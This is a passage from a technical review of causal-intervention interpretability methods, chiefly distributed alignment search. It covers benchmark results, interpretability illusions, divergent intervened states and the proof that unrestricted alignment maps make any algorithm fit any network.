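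Ordinary DAS does only moderately well on RAVEL because its loss has no term for the other attributes. For cities, swapping the continent subspace that DAS learned also changed the time zone 62% of the time. Huang and colleagues therefore added a second term that penalises changes to attributes that should stay the same. This version scored 60.1% on new entities and 65.6% on new prompts.

Even then, some attributes could not be changed separately. Changing a city's country tended to change its language, and changing its latitude tended to change its longitude. All five supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs, so the cause is probably in the model. This may not be a fault, because if Llama infers the language from the country, an exchange that truly changes the country should change the language too. Such an exchange would still get a lower RAVEL score.

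In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) found that DAS was the best of the methods they tested for locating a causal variable. Features from sparse autoencoders, which learn without labels, did no better than ordinary neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that in a later competition on the same benchmark, entries that used non-linear functions improved substantially on earlier results. MIB provides little evidence about probes, since the baseline scores that *Programmable Semantic Interventions* reprints from it include no linear probe. For the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question, Gemma-2-2B's average IIA across layers was 77% with DAS, 44% with whole-state patching and 33% with a random subspace.

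The direct evidence that DAS beats probes comes from CausalGym and RAVEL. DAS trains on nearly the same quantity that these benchmarks measure, so its wins there are unsurprising. RAVEL is more convincing, because a method can't do well on it merely by having a large effect on the answer.

### The carry digit

Addition gives DAS an unusually clear target because the carry has only two values and a well-known effect. In 1,234 + 1,321 = 2,555, the units column produces no carry. If we replace that carry value with one from a source problem whose units column does carry, the answer should become 2,565, with only the tens digit changed.

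Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, ran this test on two versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, one after supervised fine-tuning and the other after further training with reinforcement learning. Boundless DAS had 1,024 training pairs of four-digit problems. Dalton tried four layers and two places in the written working, then used a further 256 pairs to select the best result. On 64 held-out pairs:

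| Result | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the predicted answer | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Predicted change in the target digit | 1.6% | 14.1% |
| All other digits preserved | 62.5% | 90.3% |
| Share of the state exchanged | 52.2% | 51.3% |

These percentages correspond to 1 and 8 successes out of 64. The learned subspaces also took up half of a 4,096-entry state, which is very large for a variable with two values.

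Linear probes could partly decode the carry. At the end of the prompt, they identified the carry into a column with average accuracies of 71.1% and 73.8% in the two versions, compared with 57.3% for always guessing the more common value. Two thirds of the way through the written working, their accuracies were only 57.2% and 60.8%. Dalton also moved states along the probe's direction, but this favoured the predicted answer no more than moving them along random directions did.

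The search could have failed for at least four reasons even if Olmo uses carries: the carry could be at a site that Dalton didn't try, it could be spread over several tokens or layers, the encoding could be non-linear, or gradient descent could have missed a good rotation. Dalton doesn't rule out any of them. Wu and colleagues made the same general point in 2023, arguing that a perfect IIA identifies a correct causal structure but that a failure does not show that there is none.

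Another of Dalton's experiments makes it less likely that a missed rotation is the full explanation. He copied the entire state at the eight tokens before the column's calculation, using the layer that had looked most promising on 16 other problems. This requires no rotation, yet it produced the predicted answer on none of 64 pairs. Perhaps the answer depends on information at other tokens. The models often write out their carries, as in "Write down 0, carry over 1", so later layers might get the carry from those words or recompute it from the digits.

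Carries have been hard to find elsewhere too. On MIB's two-digit additions, DAS averaged an IIA of 31% for Gemma-2-2B and 54% for Llama-3.1-8B, where a random subspace scored 26%. These results are evidence against a carry variable that sits in one linear subspace at one of the searched sites. They would be stronger evidence if the same search had succeeded on a network known to add with carries, because that would show the search can detect them.

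### Variables that nobody has proposed

DAS automates the search for a variable, but the researcher must still supply the algorithm, so *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classes it as a "what-then-where" method. Fabien acknowledged the same limit for patching-based training. If a network relies on a property that humans have no word for, DAS will give either a low IIA or, perhaps worse, a moderately high one for a familiar concept that overlaps with that property.

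Testing several rival hypotheses reduces this risk. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested three hypotheses about how a model chooses the pronoun in sentences like "The technician said that ___ had completed the repair". The model might use the pronoun used earlier for the technician, the most recent pronoun, or the one stereotypically associated with the job. Using Boundless DAS, they found a subspace for each hypothesis in all six models they searched. In Llama-3.1-8B, the highest IIAs were 0.78, 0.78 and 0.74. If the researchers had tested only one hypothesis, they could have reported it as the model's mechanism.

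When Trinley and colleagues tested each rotation on data designed for the other hypotheses, the subspace for the most recent pronoun was distinct, but the other two behaved similarly. A mixture of all three mechanisms predicted 91–99.5% of the models' choices, so a fourth could explain little more on these sentences, though few tasks have so few plausible explanations.

In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues object that supervised methods favour simple concepts that people know how to label, such as tense. Their alternative needs labels only for the model's behaviour. Suppose a model reads short biographies and predicts whether each person earns a six-figure salary. It usually outputs "yes" for lawyers and "no" for painters, but for accountants it outputs "yes" more often if the person is a man. Sorting the biographies by the probability of "yes" gives four groups: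 painters, female accountants, male accountants and lawyers. The two middle groups differ only in gender, while biographies from other neighbouring groups can differ in occupation alone.

The method compresses the model's final-layer states into a few numbers, from which a simple rule must predict the group. Changing just one of those numbers must also be enough to get from some members of one group to some members of another. Goyal and colleagues prove that this recovers the true concepts, up to their order and scale, if the behaviour depends on the concepts through a linear score for each group and every concept is the only difference between some pair of groups. On artificial data with two known concepts and a linear mixture, the learned numbers had an average correlation of 0.99 with the true ones, compared with 0.76 for a method that only compresses the data. With three concepts and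 a more complicated mixture, the correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.86 for the better alternative.

This removes the need to name the concepts beforehand, but someone still has to interpret the numbers afterwards, and in a real model nobody can check the assumption about pairs of groups. Because training never changes the model's internal states, the result is closer to an unlabelled probe than to DAS. A researcher would still have to exchange the discovered concepts to find out whether the model uses them.

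*Programmable Semantic Interventions* keeps the exchange but doesn't require the researcher to specify an algorithm. Instead, the researcher lists the possible answers and states how an exchange should affect them. For a base question with options labelled X, C, P and A, the rule might be that the base run should choose the option in the same position as the source run's choice. If the source run picks its fourth option, the base run should answer "A". The target comes from the model's own probabilities on the source question, so the researcher doesn't need to know the right answer or how the model finds it.

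With the same data and amount of training, the method performed about as well as DAS on MIB, but it captured the model's mistakes better. In pairs of school science questions where Gemma-2-2B had answered the source question wrongly, the exchange transferred the wrong answer 85.9% of the time, compared with 72.1% for a subspace trained on the correct answers. The model's own answer is the right target for explaining what the model does, even when that answer is wrong.

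The researcher still has to think of the variable, here the position of the chosen option, and how much work the method saves depends on the task. To list the two possible answers for a carry, the researcher has to work out the sum with and without it, which means solving the problem by the algorithm that the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

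## When an intervention produces effects the network does not

When DAS finds a direction whose exchange changes a network's answer, researchers usually infer that the network also uses that direction without intervention. This inference assumes that the intervention changes the answer through the same steps the network normally takes. The assumption is fairly safe for whole-state patching, because the network itself computed the copied state. It is riskier for a learned direction, because the exchange combines parts of two states into a new one, and training selects those parts for their effect on the answer.

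### Two unrelated directions that work together

A state with two entries is enough to break the premise, as Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show. Suppose that switching from the base input to the source input changes the state by (1, 0), while the output depends only on the second entry. The output's gradient, its rate of change with respect to each entry, is then (0, 1). Copying the whole state does nothing, because the entry that matters is the same in both runs. But if a researcher exchanges only the diagonal direction d = (0.71, 0.71), the state moves by

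(d · change) d = 0.71 × (0.71, 0.71) = (0.5, 0.5)

and the output rises by 1/2. The second entry never differs between the two inputs, yet the exchange has changed it.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described this effect in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and called it an interpretability illusion. The diagonal mixes a causally disconnected direction, which varies with the concept but cannot affect the output, with a dormant direction, which could affect the output but hardly varies between inputs. A linear probe on the first entry would be perfectly accurate even though the network ignores that entry. The exchange therefore makes a decodable but unused concept look like a used one, which is the mistake interventions were supposed to prevent.

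The effect can even have exactly the right size. Makelov and colleagues built a network with three hidden units that copies its input x to its output:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃

With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the exchanges give:

| What the researcher exchanges | State afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
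| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The diagonal of h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Only h₃ carries the input to the output. Someone who looked only at outputs could not tell it apart from the diagonal.

### The illusion in GPT-2

To look for the same thing in a trained model, Makelov and colleagues went back to the indirect object task and GPT-2 small. The MLP block in layer 8 sits between the S-inhibition heads, which signal the repeated name's position, and the name movers, which use that signal. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this block. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for name position in the block's hidden layer and another in the residual stream just after the block. They tested both directions on new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

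The block's hidden layer has 3,072 entries, which a matrix maps to the 768 entries of the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer therefore have no effect on anything later. These dimensions make up the matrix's null space, and the remaining ones make up its row space. To test for the illusion, researchers can remove the part of the learned direction that lies in the null space and exchange only what is left. If the direction is genuine, most of the effect should remain.

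The table gives the fall in the logit difference and, in brackets, the share of answers that flipped to the other name. A fall of 100% means the model gives the two names equal logits on average.

| What the researchers exchanged | MLP block, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |
| DAS direction | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| DAS direction without its null-space part | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |

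(No direction in the residual stream is invisible to every later component, so in that column the null space is the one for the name movers' queries.)

In the MLP block, most of the effect depended on the null-space part of the direction, which cannot affect the output by itself. Exchanging the whole block made the model slightly more confident in the original answer. The null-space part also separated the two name orders much more clearly than the row-space part did, as expected if the row-space part were nearly dormant. In the residual stream, the direction kept most of its effect and was similar to the direction to which the name movers' attention was most sensitive (a cosine similarity of 0.78).

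Makelov and colleagues expect illusory directions in almost any MLP block between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The block receives the signal as part of its input, so some direction in its hidden layer will correlate with the concept, and its output matrix can write almost any vector back into the stream. Both can be true even if the block has no role in the task. When they replaced the block's weights with random ones, they found a direction with a stronger effect.

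Makelov and colleagues saw the same pattern for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. DAS found directions in MLP blocks that made the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but the effect disappeared when they removed the null-space part or exchanged the block's whole hidden state. The same pattern may explain an earlier finding about ROME, Meng and colleagues' method of editing a fact by making a small change to one block's weights. Other researchers had found that ROME edits succeed even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored, so a successful edit is poor evidence of where a model stores a fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 an edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention along one direction, and that the intervention stops working when its null-space part is removed.

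### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several of the researchers behind DAS, object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the null-space test rejects good directions. In the three-unit network, the direction of h₃ is (0, 0, 1), and its row-space part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, exchanging only this part keeps 20% of the effect, so the test would classify h₃ as an illusion.

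The 20% comes from using the row-space part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define patching along directions of length 1, and the part keeps 100% of the effect when rescaled to that length. The claim in the reply's footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger is wrong. But the rescaled test still doesn't work in the toy network, because the network has only one output. Its row space is therefore a line, and every direction that affects the output has the same row-space part after rescaling, so even the illusory diagonal keeps 100%. The test makes more sense in GPT-2, where the row space has up to 768 dimensions.

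Wu and colleagues also argue that the MLP block contained nothing that could mislead researchers. The intervention there flipped only 4.2% of answers, in a model that gets 91.6% of the sentences right, and they call this a failure to find any relevant structure. They distrust the logit measure because it can show a large change when the probabilities have barely moved. For example, if an intervention lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%.

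This is a fair warning about the measure, but flipped answers are too strict a standard for one component among many, because a component can contribute to an answer without being able to reverse it alone. In Wu and colleagues' own experiments, running DAS on single attention heads in layer 8 gave an IIA of 0% for every head, including heads 6 and 10, which Wang and colleagues had identified as carriers of the position signal. Together, those two heads scored under 20%, while the output of the whole attention layer reached about 48%.

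Their objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. An algorithm that returns the source's answer would fit such data, and many directions could probably implement it. In a conference version of their paper with the same title, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger, who co-invented DAS, co-wrote both the conference version and the reply.

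Researchers still dispute whether "illusion" is the right word. A network's states naturally vary in directions that the next layer ignores, so Wu and colleagues see no reason to expect a meaningful direction to exclude them. They compare the toy network to computing x as x − x + x, which contains two copies of x that could equally well be called the input. Makelov and colleagues accept that rotating the hidden layer makes the illusory diagonal look like the meaningful unit, and that the MLP block in GPT-2 might hold two position signals that cancel out. They consider such cancelling signals unlikely, partly because random weights give the same result and partly because circuits tend to involve few components, whereas their argument predicts an illusory direction in nearly every block along the way.

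Which side is right about cancellation matters little for deciding what GPT-2 uses. Even if two signals cancel, exchanging the whole block showed that it passes on no position information that helps to change the answer on these sentences. The learned direction does show what GPT-2 would do if someone edited its state in that way.

### States that the network never computes

Activating a dormant direction is one way to push a network into a state it would not reach by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that exchanging individual entries between states will also do this for most shapes that the set of natural states could have. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1, with (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Copying the first entry of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from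 the centre and so outside the disc.

Exchanging entries between natural states always produces another natural state only if the set of natural states contains every combination of the values that the entries can take. Among convex sets, which have no holes or dents, only a box with sides parallel to the axes meets this condition. DAS exchanges entries after a rotation, so the same argument applies with a rotated box. When the condition fails, the theorem guarantees that some pair of inputs produces an unnatural state, but it does not show that a typical pair does, or how far the result will be from the natural states.

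Grant and colleagues measured how far intervened states were from natural ones, which the network produces without intervention. They tested three methods: adding the average difference between two classes of states, replacing states with a sparse autoencoder's approximation of them, and Boundless DAS on the price task that researchers had earlier used to study Alpaca. They used the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance the points in one set must move to match another set. All three methods produced states that differed more from natural ones than two samples of natural states differed from each other.

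A divergent state need not invalidate a result. If the difference lies entirely in the null space of the next layer, the layer's output is the same as without it. The same holds if later layers depend only on whether a value is positive or negative, and the exchange changes only its size. Divergence is pernicious, in Grant and colleagues' terms, when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural states of that kind. They give an example with three units:

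unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network assigns an input to class A if the units' sum is positive. Each class has two natural states, and the difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
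| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state plus the difference: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state plus the difference: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Adding the difference moves both B states into class A, but the first moves only because of unit 3, which no natural state activates. The network therefore does not recognise class A through unit 3, even though the intervention appears completely successful.

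Hidden pathways can also have effects that a test misses. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third class, C, and a number supplied by the context. Without the intervention, the network never chooses C when this number is below 1. After the intervention on the first B state, it chooses C once the number exceeds 0.75. Someone who tested only lower values would conclude that the intervention only turns B into A.

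### A penalty for unnatural states

Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the DAS loss to keep exchanged states closer to natural ones. Suppose an exchange should produce a state with "plural" for number and "past" for tense. The researcher averages natural states with those two values, then penalises the exchanged state for differing from that average in distance and direction. A weight sets how much this penalty counts relative to the usual aim of producing the predicted answer.

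On the price task, with a 7-billion-parameter model, small penalty weights reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering IIA. The researchers also tried the penalty alone, restricted to the learned subspaces, on artificial states with ten classes. It reduced the distance along the two meaningful dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99%. The penalty also helped when they trained the alignment on one group of classes and tested it on another with different spacing. Across 30 trained alignments, the distance accounted for 73% of the variation in IIA.

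These gains on unfamiliar classes come only from small artificial problems, and the penalty requires natural examples of every combination of values. On the price task, the researchers had to generate extra prompts to get them. Grant and colleagues also warn that a hidden pathway may be active even when the distance is shorter. An average of natural states can be a state that the network treats differently from all of them. In their own example, the average of the two class A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), for which all three units give 0, so the network does not assign it to class A.

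### When part of a state has more effect than the whole

Learned directions often change the output more than copying the entire state does, which is odd, since the whole state includes the part. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain this with the same geometry as the illusion. Let Δ be the change in the state between base and source, and w the gradient of the output. To a first-order approximation, like the one behind attribution patching, copying the whole state has the effect w · Δ. Exchanging a single direction d of length 1 has the effect (w · d)(d · Δ). For a full set of perpendicular directions,

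(w · d₁)(d₁ · Δ) + (w · d₂)(d₂ · Δ) + … = w · Δ

so the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part can exceed the whole only if the others together push the output back.

Take Δ = (1, 0) again, but let the gradient be (1, 1), so the output depends on both entries.

| What the researcher exchanges | Movement of the state | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Direction (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
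| Direction (0.924, 0.383) | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| Direction (−0.383, 0.924) | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The concept lies along (1, 0), and exchanging that direction has an effect of exactly 1. Exchanging the slanted direction has an effect of 1.207 because it also moves the second entry, which the input does not change. The larger effect therefore does not mean that the slanted direction isolates the concept better. Exchanging the perpendicular direction has a negative effect only because it moves the second entry back, not because a separate mechanism opposes the concept.

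The slanted direction lies halfway between Δ and w, and no other direction has a larger effect. If θ is the angle between Δ and w, and is less than 90°, the largest possible effect of one direction relative to the whole state is

½ (1 + 1 / cos θ)

At 45°, patching the best direction has 1.207 times the effect of patching the whole state. As the angle approaches 90°, the whole state's effect approaches zero but the best direction's does not, which is the case Makelov and colleagues described.

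Whether a method picks such a direction depends on its training objective. DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the probability of the desired answer rises, so training favours directions with larger effects than the network itself produces. Training a linear probe does not favour larger effects.

### Effects just before the output

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They began with the last layer's state at the final position, which they call the readout. The model computes its answer from this state alone, so copying all of it has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. They call this total effect T.

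When trained with cross-entropy, DAS exceeded T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. Its median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times T, depending on the model. When DAS was trained from the same starting directions with a squared error that penalises effects both above and below T, the median result was 3.0% away from T. The difference must come from the loss, since the network, the data and the starting directions were the same.

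A second concept could also make whole-state patching look too weak, if it changed along with the intended one and had the opposite effect. In CausalGym's number-agreement tasks, the two subjects in each pair differ in noun as well as number. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the pairs so that only the number changed, and DAS still exceeded T by about as much, so the change of noun doesn't explain the excess. The excess also appeared on new test prompts, so overfitting doesn't explain it either.

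In tasks with only two possible answers, a formula can predict the largest effect of any single direction before one is trained. It uses the angle between the change in the state and the readout gradient. The median angle was 79.7°, for which the formula gives about 3.3. Predictions based on each task's own angle were typically within 2.1–5.6% of the largest effect found, except in Gemma-2-9B, which limits the size of its logits.

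The exceptions also fit the explanation. Words such as "ever", which normally need a word like "no" earlier in the sentence, account for nearly all the cases where some direction could exceed T but DAS with cross-entropy did not. The models already gave "ever" a probability of around 0.005 in the base run, so lowering it further would barely have reduced the cross-entropy loss.

### Effects inside the network

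At earlier layers, copying the state at one position doesn't generally reproduce the total effect, because other positions still carry information from the base input. So the reference at those layers is the measured effect of patching the whole state at the same place. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS with whole-state patching at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region in the six smallest models. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them, by a median of 0.14T.

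Since a component may matter only in combination with others, they also measured whole-state patching in its best context. They measured the effect of copying the region alone and the effect it adds when another region at the same layer is copied too, and used whichever was larger on the training pairs. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect in either setting. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 0.04T, but one in ten was above 0.43T. A map of DAS effects would make it look as if the network used the concept at all these places.

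Much of the excess comes from changes in attention. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B read "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is", and the source input was a negative review. Copying the whole state at "cherished" after layer 10 moved the answer by 0.09T, while exchanging the DAS direction moved it by 0.86T. This exchange made the last word attend more to "cherished". When Tanyel and Ayvaz froze all later attention weights at their values in the base run, the DAS effect fell to 0.09T. Across the six models, freezing attention removed 58% of DAS's total excess but left 90% of the total effect of whole-state patching.

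The choice of target also matters inside the network. Training with a squared error toward T still produced an excess, because most places carry only part of the total effect. When the target was instead the effect of whole-state patching at the same place, training produced nearly that effect. An excess can also occur without training. Outside the indirect object task, the average difference between classes produced 0.88 times the summed effect of whole-state patching and the average gradient produced 0.93 times, but the direction halfway between them produced 2.11 times.

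This could matter for safety work that trains an intervention to remove a harmful behaviour. The intervention might suppress the behaviour through a pathway the model does not normally use and leave the usual pathway intact. Tanyel and Ayvaz raise this as an open question, since their experiments test exchanges between inputs but do not test steering or deletion.

### CausalGym reconsidered

Comparing DAS with whole-state patching changes how to interpret its win over linear probes on CausalGym. The benchmark's published scores for DAS are typically 2.1 to 3.1 times those for whole-state patching. Better places to intervene in the sentence do not explain this lead. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the maps for six models and compared the two methods at the places where DAS did best. DAS's advantage there was about as large as its overall lead.

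The released code also has a mistake that affects 19 of the 29 tasks: it swaps the token positions for the base and source inputs. After this was corrected, linear probes and differences between class averages scored close to whole-state patching on those tasks, so the published scores for probes are probably too low. DAS still had the highest scores on all 19 tasks in the re-run, which covered five model sizes, but scoring above whole-state patching does not show that a direction is more accurate. This benchmark provides only weak evidence that DAS finds the concept better than a probe does.

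At least one conclusion from CausalGym still holds. Arora and colleagues used DAS to trace how information about words like "no" moves through Pythia-1B, and the path they described matches the places where whole-state patching has its largest effects.

Benchmarks that count correct answers can hide the problem. Once whole-state patching and DAS both produce the desired answer on every pair, their accuracies are equal even if one has three times the effect of the other. When whole-state patching still makes errors, DAS can look more accurate than the network itself. At the readout, this happened in 555 of the 1,103 cases where DAS exceeded T.

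### A check for reported effects

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose that anyone who reports the effect of a learned direction should also do the following:

1. Measure whole-state patching at the same place, in its best context, with a confidence interval.
2. Report the learned effect divided by the whole-state effect. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective.
3. If only the learned direction has an effect, do not treat it as evidence that the network uses that place.

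They also recommend repeating the exchange with attention frozen. The check takes at most five patched runs per pair of inputs and requires no training beyond that of the direction itself. For the film review, with effects as multiples of T, it gives:

| Place | DAS | Whole state | Ratio | DAS effect lost with attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 3% |
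| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 89% |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 0% |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | none | 88% |

The DAS effect at "cherished" overstates how much that word's state contributes at layer 10. The network does carry the sentiment through that word, though, so the excess does not refute the claim that it uses the concept. At "I", there is no evidence that the network uses the concept. It might still use it there, because the reference copies at most two regions together and would miss a concept that requires three.

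The ratio compares only the sizes of effects, so a wrong direction can pass. In the three-unit network, patching the illusory diagonal has the same effect as patching the whole state. Conversely, patching the direction that Makelov and colleagues accepted in GPT-2's residual stream has a larger effect than patching the whole state (140.7% against 123.6%), although several other tests support that direction.

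Whole-state patching also works as a reference only when the desired answer is the source input's own answer. In many causal abstraction experiments, the desired answer is different. In the three-digit adder, exchanging the partial sum should give a total that neither run produces, but copying the entire hidden layer gives the source's answer. Whole-state patching would therefore not produce the desired total even if the network computed and used the partial sum exactly as the algorithm predicts.

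## How much freedom the mapping may have, and whether the answer is unique

DAS looks for a concept by rotating the network's state and exchanging some of the rotated coordinates. The definition of causal abstraction allows any alignment map that is invertible, so that the researcher can turn the altered coordinates back into a state for the rest of the network to process. A more flexible map could find concepts with a non-linear encoding, which a rotation would miss. But in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, if any invertible map is allowed, every algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. A researcher would then learn nothing about how the network works from a perfect IIA.

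### Why an unrestricted map always succeeds

The theorem makes five assumptions:

1. Someone could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended. This holds for text and for digital images.
2. Different inputs always produce different states, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it.
4. The network has room for each of the algorithm's variables, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
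5. The network gives the right answer to every input.

Sutter and colleagues proved that the assumption that no layer loses information holds with probability 1 for a transformer with random weights, ignoring rounding. The assumption about outputs can fail in language models with large vocabularies, though it seems to hold in practice.

A version of the three-digit adder shows why the proof works. Suppose a network stores the total of its digits in one entry and the digits themselves, written as a single number, in another:

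h = (x + y + z, 100x + 10y + z)

output = 1 · h₁ + 0 · h₂

The base (1, 3, 5) gives the state (9, 135), and the source (4, 5, 6) gives (15, 456). The network never computes x + y. An invertible map can still make it look as if it did:

1. For every state that some input produces, set both new coordinates to the three-digit number. The base becomes (135, 135) and the source becomes (456, 456).
2. Declare that the first coordinate stands for the partial sum x + y. Copying it from the source into the base gives (456, 135).
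3. No input produces two different coordinates, so the map can turn this pair back into any unused state. The pair identifies both inputs, which is enough to work out the algorithm's prediction: 4 + 5 + 5 = 14.
4. Turn the pair into an unused state whose first entry is 14, such as (14, 1456135).

The network then outputs 14, as the two-step algorithm predicts. The same construction works for every pair of inputs and for competing algorithms. If the algorithm adds y and z first, it predicts 1 + 5 + 6 = 12, so the map turns (456, 135) into (12, 1456135) instead. The map is a lookup table of the algorithm's answers, and the network only outputs the first number in the pair.

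The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer. There are always unused states left, because the listed inputs produce only countably many states, while uncountably many states lead to each output.

The network must already give the right answer on its own, because exchanging a state with itself changes nothing. When the base and source inputs differ, the map can supply the right answer even if the network could not have found it.

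### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The proof shows that a suitable map exists but not that training would find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore repeated the DAS experiments with a reversible neural network in place of the rotation. One task required judging two pairs of objects. When linear maps were used to find the check on each pair, IIA fell sharply in the third layer, which suggests that the concept is easier to find in earlier layers. With the flexible map, IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers, so it no longer indicated where the concept was easier to find.

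The most flexible map also reached an IIA above 80% on untrained networks with random weights. But when the proposed variable was a copy of the first object, IIA stayed near 50% with every type of map. Further tests suggested that the state contained the object and that the reversible network was too small to extract it.

In another experiment, researchers used interchange intervention training to build a known algorithm into each of two networks. The task was to output "true" if pairs a and b both match or pairs b and c both match. The first algorithm checks "a and b" and "b and c" separately, then asks whether either holds. The second, which is equivalent, checks "a or c" and then requires b as well. In the network trained on the first algorithm, linear maps gave that algorithm a perfect IIA at the trained layer and the second about 0.75. In the network trained on the second, they gave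 the second a perfect IIA and the first about 0.65. With the flexible map, the difference almost vanished in both networks, so researchers could not have identified from the scores alone which algorithm each network followed.

The results were similar for language models. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the IOI task. The proposed variable was the order of the names, which distinguishes "Anna and Ben … Anna gave it to" from "Anna and Ben … Ben gave it to". With the flexible map, untrained models of every size reached a perfect IIA. The map also aligned the algorithm with the fully trained 31M and 70M models, which cannot do the task, though less well than with their untrained versions. They suggest that the states of these small models bunch together late in training, which makes information harder to extract.

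The 410M model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map had a nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training, even before the first step. The IIA of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy and was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model.

A flexible probe can compute a concept that the network doesn't. A flexible alignment map can do the same, and it can also compute the task's answer. Intervening through such a map then changes the network's output exactly as the concept's role predicts, so the change doesn't show that the concept has that role in the network.

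### Why linear maps are not a complete solution

The obvious response is to allow only linear maps, as most studies already do. This is reasonable if the network encodes the concept linearly, but some networks do not. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe small recurrent networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. In these networks, a vector's direction encodes the symbol and its size encodes the position. If the same symbol occurs twice, both occurrences lie along one line, so no linear subspace holds the symbol at just one position. As of 2025, they knew of no pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly. Linear maps may therefore miss little in practice, but linear methods are poorly suited to checking this.

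Linear maps can also find concepts that the network does not use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Parasite Features* with a made-up English rule in which masculine subjects take a singular verb and feminine subjects take a plural one, as in "the man is" and "the woman are". An alignment map can find this rule if the model has one direction that separates the subjects by gender and another that controls the number of the verb, because the map can join the two even if the model never connects them.

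General linear maps do this more easily than rotations. Exchanging one coordinate of a linearly transformed state gives

h′ = h_b + (u · h_s − u · h_b) v, where u · v = 1

The exchange measures the difference between the base and source states along u and adds it along v. If the map is a rotation, u and v must be the same unit vector, but a general invertible map allows them to differ.

Suppose the first entry of a state is −1 for masculine and +1 for feminine, and the second is −1 for singular and +1 for plural. The network outputs "are" if the second entry is positive and "is" if it is negative. The base is "the man", with the state (−1, −1), and the source is "the woman", with (+1, −1).

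| Exchange | u | v | State afterwards | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender entry alone | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | is |
| Best rotation | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 0) | tie |
| General linear map | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | are |

The general map turns a difference in gender into a difference in number. This resembles the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described, except that theirs activates a direction that hardly varies between inputs. Here the network uses the second entry all the time, and (−1, 1) is its normal state for "the men", so a check for unnatural states would find nothing wrong.

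Sutter and colleagues proved that such a map exists whenever one direction cleanly separates the inputs by the concept, another controls the output, and the states within each class are close enough together along the separating direction. They proved a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

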